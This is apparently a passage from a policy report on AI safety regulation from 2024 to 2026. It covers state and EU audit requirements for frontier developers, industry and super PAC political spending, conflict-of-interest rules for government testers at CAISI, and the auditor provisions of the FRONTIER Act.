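Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a threshold based on size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. Taken at face value, his argument is a reason to examine more models, and he did not base the veto on the audit clause.

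### Two audit clauses removed

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which relied mostly on disclosure. The July version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators deleted that requirement in early September, shortly before the final votes, and Anthropic endorsed the bill within days. Technology companies had opposed compulsory audits elsewhere as too burdensome, but the evidence is too thin to say who secured the deletion or whether Anthropic asked for it.

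The law that Newsom signed requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to report how much outsiders took part in testing a new model, but a developer can comply by reporting that it used no outside assessors.

New York's RAISE Act, also signed in late 2025, had a similar history. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the state originally passed an audit requirement but dropped it during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Accounts of the final law differ. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says it kept a single audit, due when a developer grows large enough to fall under the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which the law firm wrote for clients who have to comply, finds no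 equivalent of Illinois's audit duty in either New York or California.

### Why the audit survived in Illinois

Illinois passed the first American law to require annual outside audits of frontier developers. Its Senate approved SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout. The nonprofit Secure AI defended the audit clause in particular. In a statement quoted by StateScoop, Anthropic praised Illinois for combining transparency with independent verification.

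TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit. Its representative told a committee that the state would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that legislators had checked whether enough auditors existed. They had found small specialist firms and large international accounting firms able to do the work, so they were "comfortable keeping it in the bill".

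That is the most direct evidence of why the clause survived, but other features of the bill also made it easier to accept. It covered only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators postponed the audits to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. The maximum penalty is $3 million, or 0.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The audit only checks whether a developer follows the safety framework it wrote for itself, so a developer with a weak framework could still be found fully compliant.

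Amendments clarified who was qualified to be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. CBS News reports that they addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency, but doesn't say who wanted which change. The developer still hires its auditor. Didech's answer about supply doesn't resolve the problem of independence, because a small specialist firm may depend on one or two developers for its income, and a large accounting firm may hope to sell developers consulting.

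TechNet's objection is also weak evidence of any single company's position. Meta lists TechNet among the associations it worked with in 2025, along with NetChoice, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and the AI Alliance, which had all opposed SB 1047 the year before. But Meta says membership doesn't mean it endorses a group's policies. Its agreement with TechNet about the Illinois audit is therefore only an inference from its documented support for the groups.

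### External evaluation in the European code

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The EU then had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. One question during the drafting, in 2024 and 2025, was whether developers could do all of this evaluation themselves. Industry groups argued that compulsory outside assessment went beyond the law. The Act's preamble, which mentions "internal or independent external testing", gave this argument some support.

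The Code's third draft, published in March 2025, and its final version that July kept external evaluation. But a developer may skip it if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception resembles the waivers that the Food and Drug Administration gave to scarce experts. However, the developer conducts the search and has a reason to fail. The Code suggests a public call for applicants, which would at least let outsiders see how hard the developer tried.

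Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal applied to the Code as a whole, so it doesn't establish that Meta objected to outside evaluators.

In all the texts for which the terms are clear, the developer picks the examiner.

| Text | Outside examination | Outcome | Who picks the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
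| SB 1047 | Annual compliance audit from 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developer, under rules the state had yet to write |
| SB 53 | Annual audit from 2030, in one version | Clause deleted in 2025 | Developer, in the deleted clause |
| SB 315 | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Law since 2026 | Developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluation before release, with exceptions | Final in 2025; signing is voluntary | Developer |

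### Cost, secrets and immature tests

The National Venture Capital Association counted more than 4,200 AI start-ups in California that had raised money since 2020. Much of the cost of an audit is the same for small and large companies. A $2 million audit would take 0.4 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 10 percent for one earning $20 million. The thresholds in SB 1047 and SB 315 exempted nearly all small firms, which answers the objection that they would bear a disproportionate cost. Investors made a stronger argument that start-ups build on large open-weight models and would suffer if liability made developers stop releasing them. This was a serious objection to SB 1047, but an audit requirement without liability gives developers much less reason to withhold a model.

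Separating testers from AI companies could even reduce costs for small firms if developers paid for testing through a levy based on their size, like the one that funds the audit regulator.

Developers also have a legitimate worry that testing could expose their secrets. An evaluator may see an unreleased model, its safeguards and the ways around them, and each additional person with access could leak what they see. An auditor who examines several developers might carry one company's methods to the next. Legislators can respond with confidentiality duties, as Illinois did, or have the work done on the developer's premises. Separation could increase the risk of leaks if the government assigned auditors, because a developer could not turn away a firm whose security it distrusted. But a cooling-off period would reduce the risk, because an evaluator's employees could not move straight to a competitor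 with what they had learned.

Others argued that nobody yet knows how to do these tests well. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* called them technically infeasible. This difficulty is real but matters less for the Illinois audit, because checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. TechNet objected to requiring subjective determinations now, but their subjectivity is also a reason to care who makes them.

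### State laws and China

When Meta launched a national political committee in 2025, its vice-president Brian Rice complained of "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", according to Quartz's *Meta's next political bet on AI will be at the state level* (2025). A developer that sells one model everywhere might face several audits of the same safety plan, each with its own definitions, deadlines and auditor qualifications. The repeated work would cost money without making the model safer.

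State legislators answered that they were copying each other's bills. Illinois modelled its bill on those of California and New York, and WTOP News reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice. That answer is weakest on audits, where Illinois went further than the other two. A federal law could require a single audit that every state accepts. Overriding state laws without such a replacement would end the duplication, but it would also end the audit requirement. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

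Trade groups and some developers warned that strict rules would help China. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent the software and consumer-electronics industries, said in a letter that SB 1047 would weaken national security. Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* (February 2026) that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied aggressively against state safety rules on similar grounds. This argument is stronger the longer a rule delays a model. A test of 20 business days would delay a release by about a month, or less if the evaluator began during training, while Illinois's yearly audit doesn't delay releases.

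The warning applies better to what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026. He wanted governments to be able to block a dangerous model and to require independent testing for risks such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. A government with that power could block a release by mistake or for too long. Competitors made the China argument against these proposals. One reply is that the United States would also lose its advantage if an adversary stole a model or turned it against the country, and testing can find the weaknesses that would allow this before release.

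### Testing as a barrier to rivals

The trade association Chamber of Progress (2024) claimed that SB 1047 would limit competition. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports that critics later said the same of Anthropic's support for regulation, though the company says its concern about safety is genuine. Stokel-Walker pointed out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (November 2026) that the large American laboratories were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were reducing their commercial advantage.

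The charge applies Stigler's theory to AI. A large developer already employs safety researchers, lawyers and security staff, so a testing law may require little extra work from it, while a new competitor would have to hire these people first. Open-weight developers have another problem, because nobody can recall copies of a model that others have downloaded and changed. A company that runs its model on its own computers can fix or withdraw it after a bad test. A law that requires developers to keep control of their models can therefore make open release unlawful without mentioning it. Wiener amended SB 1047 so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, which met part of this objection.

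Illinois fits the theory only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, supported the law, but its revenue threshold places the cost on them and exempts smaller competitors. A Chinese laboratory that gives its models away might earn too little to be covered. If OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to keep out competitors, the law was a poor way to do it. They may have had other motives, such as getting a certificate that reassures customers or a mild state law that could become the model for a federal one, though these are also inferences.

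The charge that testing protects established companies would be stronger against a law with a low threshold and very few approved auditors. If developers chose their own auditors, the largest developers would probably reserve the best ones with long contracts, and a newcomer might wait months for permission to release. A public body that assigned auditors could give the newcomer a place in the queue. So someone who fears that testing will protect established companies has a reason to support separation, at least in who chooses the auditor. A strict ban on auditors who used to work for AI companies would instead favour the established companies if it reduced the supply of auditors.

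### The money behind each side

Much of the political money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It favors light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each.

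*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, among the large gifts to the Leading the Future network, and names the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway as donors. The network has one arm for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run issue ads without disclosing its donors. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

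OpenAI backed the Illinois bill in the same year that Brockman, its president, helped finance a network opposed to separate state rules, so his gift is not evidence of the company's position on audits.

Public First, founded to oppose Leading the Future, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and other Anthropic employees gave more than $1 million in total. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, connects these donations to mandatory testing and audits. Anthropic itself gave $40 million in two instalments to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had ruled out using the first $20 million for campaigning in federal races. Many earlier news reports had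 assumed that the money would pay for campaigning. Anthropic later said that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election.

The gifts can still affect elections despite the restriction. Such a nonprofit may not make campaigning its primary activity, which is usually read to mean that campaigning must take up less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend almost as much of other donors' money on elections and stay under half. Transformer notes that Public First also benefited from the belief that Anthropic was paying for campaigns, because it made the group look like a credible opponent.

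Meta concentrated on state governments, where most testing bills had started. It runs four committees and committed $65 million to them, but took back $25 million in the summer of 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them. Meta and Google also provided most of the funding for California Leads, which says it does not advocate for any particular issue.

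| Group | Main donors | Money | Aim | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | At least $54 million spent | Light national rules that override state laws | 41 of 48 candidates elected, two races undecided |
| Public First | Amodei, Anthropic employees and other safety advocates | More than $63 million spent, by its own count | Stronger safeguards, including testing | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
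| Meta's four committees | Meta | $65 million committed, $25 million refunded | State politicians friendly to AI | At least three of five California legislative candidates elected |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | $17 million spent | Moderate state legislators | Most favoured Democrats won; several Republicans lost |

The congressional results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the California results from Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to California's* (2026). None of the aims in the table concerns whether testers are independent. Leading the Future's aim would affect outside testing indirectly, because a national law that overrode state laws could cancel the Illinois audit. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* identifies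 the fate of state laws as a central dispute between the two sides.

### The New York primary and the November elections

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 and lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates from election filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this one.

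The result was a limited victory for Leading the Future because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The network may have wanted to warn other legislators that writing an AI law could hurt them in elections, a tactic the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. But the defeat also mobilised safety advocates. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI employees, and Conway said he would not give again.

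By autumn both networks had largely withdrawn from close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's high success rate in November is weak evidence of influence, since many of its candidates would have won anyway. Its largest spending on a competitive race went to Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate seat in South Carolina despite $4.8 million from two linked committees. It also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

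Two legislators who wrote state AI laws, Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Their elections don't prove that voters wanted outside audits. Public anger about AI centred on data centres and jobs. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a wider Democratic victory over candidates supported by technology donors. In California's legislative races the same month, most candidates backed by the industry won.

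The new Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) lists independent evaluation of frontier models among the leading proposals, but legislators haven't agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws. One draft, a reworked FRONTIER Act, would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats will have 56, so they would need at least four Republican votes, and then President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

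## AI, 2026: can government test models without people from the laboratories?

Any federal testing law will need officials to run or supervise the tests. CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests models now, has had three heads since April 2026, and the latest is only acting. The first had worked at Anthropic and lasted four days. Opponents of strict conflict-of-interest rules can argue that the government needs to hire people who have worked at AI companies, because hardly anyone else knows how to test a frontier model.

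### The argument from laboratory expertise

The argument depends on four premises: few people are qualified to test frontier models, most of them have ties to the laboratories, strict rules would keep them out of government, and nobody else could do the work. If any of these is false, the government can have both strict rules and competent testers.

Different people have made different parts of this argument, so the complete version is partly a reconstruction. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo came close to making it in April 2024, when she announced senior appointments to the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes her as saying, "We need the top talent our nation has to offer." She was defending particular people and didn't say that conflict rules threatened to keep them out.

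Hatheway, who supports separation, writes that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, whose pay universities can't match. Hatheway concludes that governments and donors should fund independent institutes with their own computers. So people can agree that experts are scarce and still disagree about whether to accept experts' ties to the laboratories or to train and pay other people.

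Neither of Hatheway's figures shows how scarce the experts are. Hatheway gives no count for "most researchers", and the private sector is much larger than the handful of companies that train frontier models, so a new PhD who joins a bank, for example, has no tie to OpenAI. The number of qualified people also depends on the job. Testing whether a model can break into a network takes security specialists, many of whom have never worked for an AI company, and testing whether it can help with biological weapons takes biologists. Checking whether a developer followed its own safety plan is closer to ordinary auditing, and Illinois legislators thought they had found enough firms for that. The shortage is most believable for tests of whether a model deceives its makers or escapes their control, since the laboratories and a few nonprofits developed most of the methods.

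### Paul Christiano at the AI Safety Institute

Paul Christiano's career fits the argument well. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing project became METR.

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST, the institute's parent agency, had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. At least two anonymous sources said that the choice came directly from Raimondo and was rushed through the hiring process. They also said employees feared that the institute's objectivity could be compromised by Christiano's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to humanity's distant future.

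Those objections concerned his beliefs and the way Raimondo hired him. The report doesn't mention OpenAI shares or any hope of returning to the company, so a rule about financial interests would not have addressed the objections.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But he said that if an appointment drove out NIST's best scientists, the secretary should weigh that loss and reconsider.

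Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano, whose job, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, was to design and conduct tests for capabilities that matter to national security. There is too little evidence to say whether anyone resigned in protest. Christiano stayed on under President Trump, and in the summer of 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited him as an example of the office's technical talent, which many people considered among the strongest in Washington.

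A lifetime ban on former laboratory employees would have deprived the government of his work, but a two-year cooling-off period would not have, because he had left OpenAI about three years earlier.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation said in its announcement that he was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI and would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects CAISI's tests from his new loyalty, but it also prevents CAISI from using him for the work that justified hiring him. For a specialist whose conflict touches the whole field, recusal can have the same effect as exclusion, though people usually call it a milder remedy.

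Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence regulation. Christiano, the official OpenAI recruited, estimated in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) a 15 percent risk over three years that people would permanently lose control of AI, and said he joined hoping to help reduce that risk by overseeing safety at OpenAI. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a reason to want outside testers.

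### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then replaced him soon after he started. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said it had decided to go in a different direction, but gave no financial reason. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, and Transformer also mentions the administration's antipathy to the company. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

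The reported objection to Burns concerned only Anthropic, and the White House asked him to resign, which looks like hostility to his former employer. An objection based on a financial conflict would depend on what he owned and whether he planned to go back. It would apply equally to shares in OpenAI, and he could have resolved it by selling any shares or stepping aside from some tests. There isn't enough evidence to say whether he held shares in either company or gave any up to take the job.

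A more defensible version of the White House's worry is that companies and officials might doubt the fairness of a tester whose director had just left a company in open conflict with the government. Recusal from Anthropic's models would have met that concern, but it would have kept the director from working on Anthropic's Mythos, the model that most alarmed officials that spring.

Dean Ball, who had helped shape the administration's early AI policies, reportedly protested against the removal. He later joined OpenAI to lead a frontier policy team, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so his new job gives him no obvious commercial motive to have defended a former Anthropic researcher.

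Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then also became CAISI's acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Burns's removal thus deprived CAISI of a technical director without giving it a lasting replacement, though Fall may have left for reasons unrelated to how he got the post.

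Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, an adviser in President Biden's White House, had used a little-known law to hire staff with ties to a nonprofit. A major investor in Anthropic funded that nonprofit, and some people called the arrangement a conflict of interest. A rule that covered only officials' own shares would miss the alleged tie between the investor and the staff, because it runs through the nonprofit.

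### What American law already permits

Section 208 of the criminal code, the main federal law on officials' financial interests, forbids an executive branch employee to take a personal and substantial part in a particular matter that would affect her finances. The same rule applies if the matter would affect the finances of her spouse, her minor children, or any organisation she serves as a director or is negotiating to join. A CAISI tester who owns Anthropic shares therefore may not test Anthropic's model, but the law doesn't stop her from working at CAISI. Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board would oblige him to stay out of OpenAI's affairs even if he had not promised to. His recusal from every evaluation goes further, and removes any doubt about tests of OpenAI's rivals.

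She can comply by recusing herself or selling the shares. If the agency directs her to sell, she can apply for a certificate that postpones the tax on her gains, provided she puts the money into government bonds or a diversified fund. Regulations also exempt up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in a matter that involves specific companies. The exemption doesn't cover shares in a private company.

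The official who appointed her can also grant a waiver, after deciding in writing that her interest is too small to be likely to affect her work. For advisory committee members, the law also allows a waiver if the need for the person outweighs the conflict. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, waivers for investments in AI and cryptocurrency. A waiver doesn't depend on technical skill. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sacks's expertise was in technology investments, not in evaluating models.

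Under a separate ethics rule, an official should normally stay out of matters in which her former company is a party for one year, unless her agency authorises her to take part. The period is two years if the company gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 before she joined the government. Under these rules, Burns could have directed CAISI from his first day and either left Anthropic's tests to a deputy or obtained permission to supervise them.

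Restrictions after government service are looser. A former tester may work for a developer whose models she tested, as long as she stepped aside from its tests once she began discussing the job. She may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter she handled, and very senior officials must wait at least a year before lobbying their old agency.

Current law therefore doesn't keep laboratory experts out, and the warning about lost talent applies only to proposals for stricter rules. A divestiture rule would lose the people who refuse to sell their shares. Someone who sold shares in a fast-growing developer would give up future growth that could be worth many times a government salary. The tax matters less, because the certificate postpones it. Such warnings deserve some caution, since the NIH's scientists made them in 2005 and their research output did not clearly suffer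 afterwards. But few of those scientists are likely to have held a stake comparable to an early employee's in a leading AI company.

### A shortage of experts or a shortage of money

CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings its money for 2026 to about $15 million. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press, counting only the yearly appropriation, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

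By these figures, UK AISI also has up to twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on computing or higher salaries. There isn't enough evidence to compare the two institutes' pay. But most American civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000 in basic salary, far less than the laboratories offer an experienced researcher.

The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that money and staff make a difference, but it may understate CAISI's work, because developers decide which findings to publish. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments, so outsiders can't check whether it also found vulnerabilities.

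UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, so the institute doesn't show that a government can manage without people from the laboratories. She now also advises the prime minister on AI. But Britain also found expertise within the state when it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director in September 2025. Security agencies train people to attack and defend computer systems, and these people need never have worked for an AI developer.

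American experts have had reasons unrelated to ethics rules to avoid CAISI. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Later that month, Fortune (2025) reported that planned layoffs at NIST might end the institute, because most of its employees were still on probation and easy to dismiss. A researcher who gave up a laboratory salary to work there would risk losing the new job within a year.

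A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million, the most that the House's spending rules currently allow the bill to authorise. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million, move the office out of NIST and have it license independent verification organisations. Some legislators have discussed moving the office to a different department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth might conflict with safety. Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission worried about the same kind of conflict between its two missions. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the office more money and support, so it is on record as favouring a stronger government tester, though not necessarily a more separate one.

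Hiring testers with no ties to industry doesn't protect them from politicians. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the administration had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared findings might be altered or softened to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI influence and money.

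A similar dispute arose in May over a planned White House group to consider how to oversee new models. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* objected that the group would reportedly include only government and industry. The research institute warned that this would formalise collaboration with the companies under evaluation while leaving out independent researchers, labour representatives and state regulators. If the government doesn't invite independent experts, their absence from the group isn't evidence that none exist.

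### Experts from outside the companies

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel whose members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The panel can warn the European Commission about dangerous general-purpose models, and the Commission may appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. Each member must publish a declaration of interests, but the Act itself sets no waiting period for people who used to work for a provider.

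The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members. A full panel would suggest that a strict rule leaves enough experts, but there is too little information to tell whether the Commission filled every seat or how many applicants it rejected because of their ties. Members also serve part-time and can keep their university posts, so finding 60 willing advisers would not prove that a government could hire 60 full-time testers.

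New York is recruiting from universities too. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced a centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems independently, arguing that the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda gave $30 million, and the state and its university system are adding $25 million, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). More than 80 scientists and researchers from across the state will contribute. If spread over five years, the $55 million would give the centre $11 million a year, slightly more than Congress gives CAISI.

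This is the best evidence against the claim that nobody else could do the work, but the centre had not yet opened when Hochul announced it. A professor who contributes a few days a month cannot replace a full-time tester who has a week to examine an unreleased model. A university post does not guarantee independence either. Hatheway notes that academics often depend on corporate partnerships for computing power, and that this influences what they study. One of the centre's leaders, Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, was a vice-president at Microsoft Research until 2017. A lifetime ban on testing a former employer's models would exclude her from testing Microsoft's, though few people would consider a job that ended nine years ago disqualifying.

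### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented only to show how the premises combine. Suppose 400 people in a country are qualified to test frontier models, and 280 of them (70 percent) have ties to a developer. One in ten would accept a government job at current pay, and the government needs 24 testers.

| Rule | Who would serve | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% of all 400 | 40 |
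| Exclusion of everyone with ties | 10% of the 120 without ties | 12 |
| Divestiture, which half of the willing people with ties accept | The same 12, and half of the 28 with ties | 26 |
| Exclusion, with better pay doubling willingness | 20% of the 120 without ties | 24 |

Excluding people with ties to the laboratories would, at current pay, leave the government with 12 of the 24 testers it needs, as expected under the argument from expertise. But a supporter of exclusion can accept every figure about scarcity and ties and still argue that higher pay would bring the number to 24. The result depends on how many people are willing to serve. The government can find all 24 if at least 20 percent of the 120 eligible people would take the job.

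Under divestiture, whether the government has enough testers depends on how many people would sell their holdings. It needs 24 testers and has 12 without ties, so 12 of the 28 willing people with ties, or about 43 percent, would have to sell. If only a third agreed, it would have about 21 testers, which is too few.

A cooling-off period reduces the number of people who count as having ties. If half of the 280 left their companies more than two years ago and kept no shares, the rule would bar only the other 140. It would leave 260 people eligible, and 26 of them would serve at current pay. The government would get as many testers as under divestiture without asking anyone to sell shares.

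Better pay would be affordable in this example. An extra $150,000 a year for each of 24 testers would cost $3.6 million a year. That is more than a third of CAISI's appropriation but less than 4 percent of the $100 million in the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Elwell's estimate for the aviation agency also concerned money more than a lack of experts. Nobody knows whether $150,000 would double the number of willing AI testers, and protection from sudden dismissal might attract as many.

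The calculation assumes that all 400 people are interchangeable, which favours excluding people from the laboratories. If only six people could test whether a model hides its intentions, and five of them worked for developers, doubling everyone's pay would not produce a second independent specialist. The government would then do better to grant a waiver for that one test, and publish its reasons, than to exempt everyone from the laboratories.

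### Access to models and their secrets

A fully staffed and well-paid testing office would still depend on developers for the models. Hiring a former Anthropic researcher, for example, doesn't give CAISI a right to see Anthropic's next model. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed during the Biden administration to let the institute test models before release. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website that described CAISI's newer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

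Access can also be too shallow to be useful. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking went through may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. To find it, she needs a record of every step, which the company holds when it runs the agent on its own computers.

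Former employees can partly make up for poor access, because they know what to ask for and may recognise an evasive answer. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, because developers release new models every few months. Former employees may also have signed confidentiality agreements that forbid them to use what they know. The tester can get current information only from the company, which must either agree to share it or be compelled to by law.

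Government testers also depend on computing power, and Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's supply for AI. The Binghamton centre will be able to use Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between New York and private institutions that Secunda chairs. With those computers, the centre could study open-weight models without anyone's permission. For closed models, it will at first rely mainly on documents. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to submit detailed safety frameworks, which Hochul's office hopes the centre's researchers will examine.

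Even good access to models doesn't ensure that anyone uses the test results. In 2026 the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the model in question only days before it went offline, and according to Transformer the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president had more influence. The government could block a model, but its testers had no formal role in that decision.

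Voluntary access also creates a conflict of interest that ethics forms don't record. Even a CAISI tester who has never worked for a developer and owns no shares in one knows that a harsh report could lead the company to withhold its next model. A legal duty to provide access would remove that pressure, whether or not the tester had once worked for the company.

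## AI, 2026: who pays and chooses the auditor

A government with too few testers of its own can license private auditors and make developers hire them. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors. Their earlier draft gave that job to CAISI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill had not become law by December. It sets some rules on auditors' independence but leaves most for the Commerce Department to write later.

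### Two examinations in one bill

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework, much as Illinois does. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. The auditor doesn't need a licence.

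A very large developer must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), which judges whether the framework is good enough. The framework passes if the developer controls its risks well enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk of catastrophe. The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.

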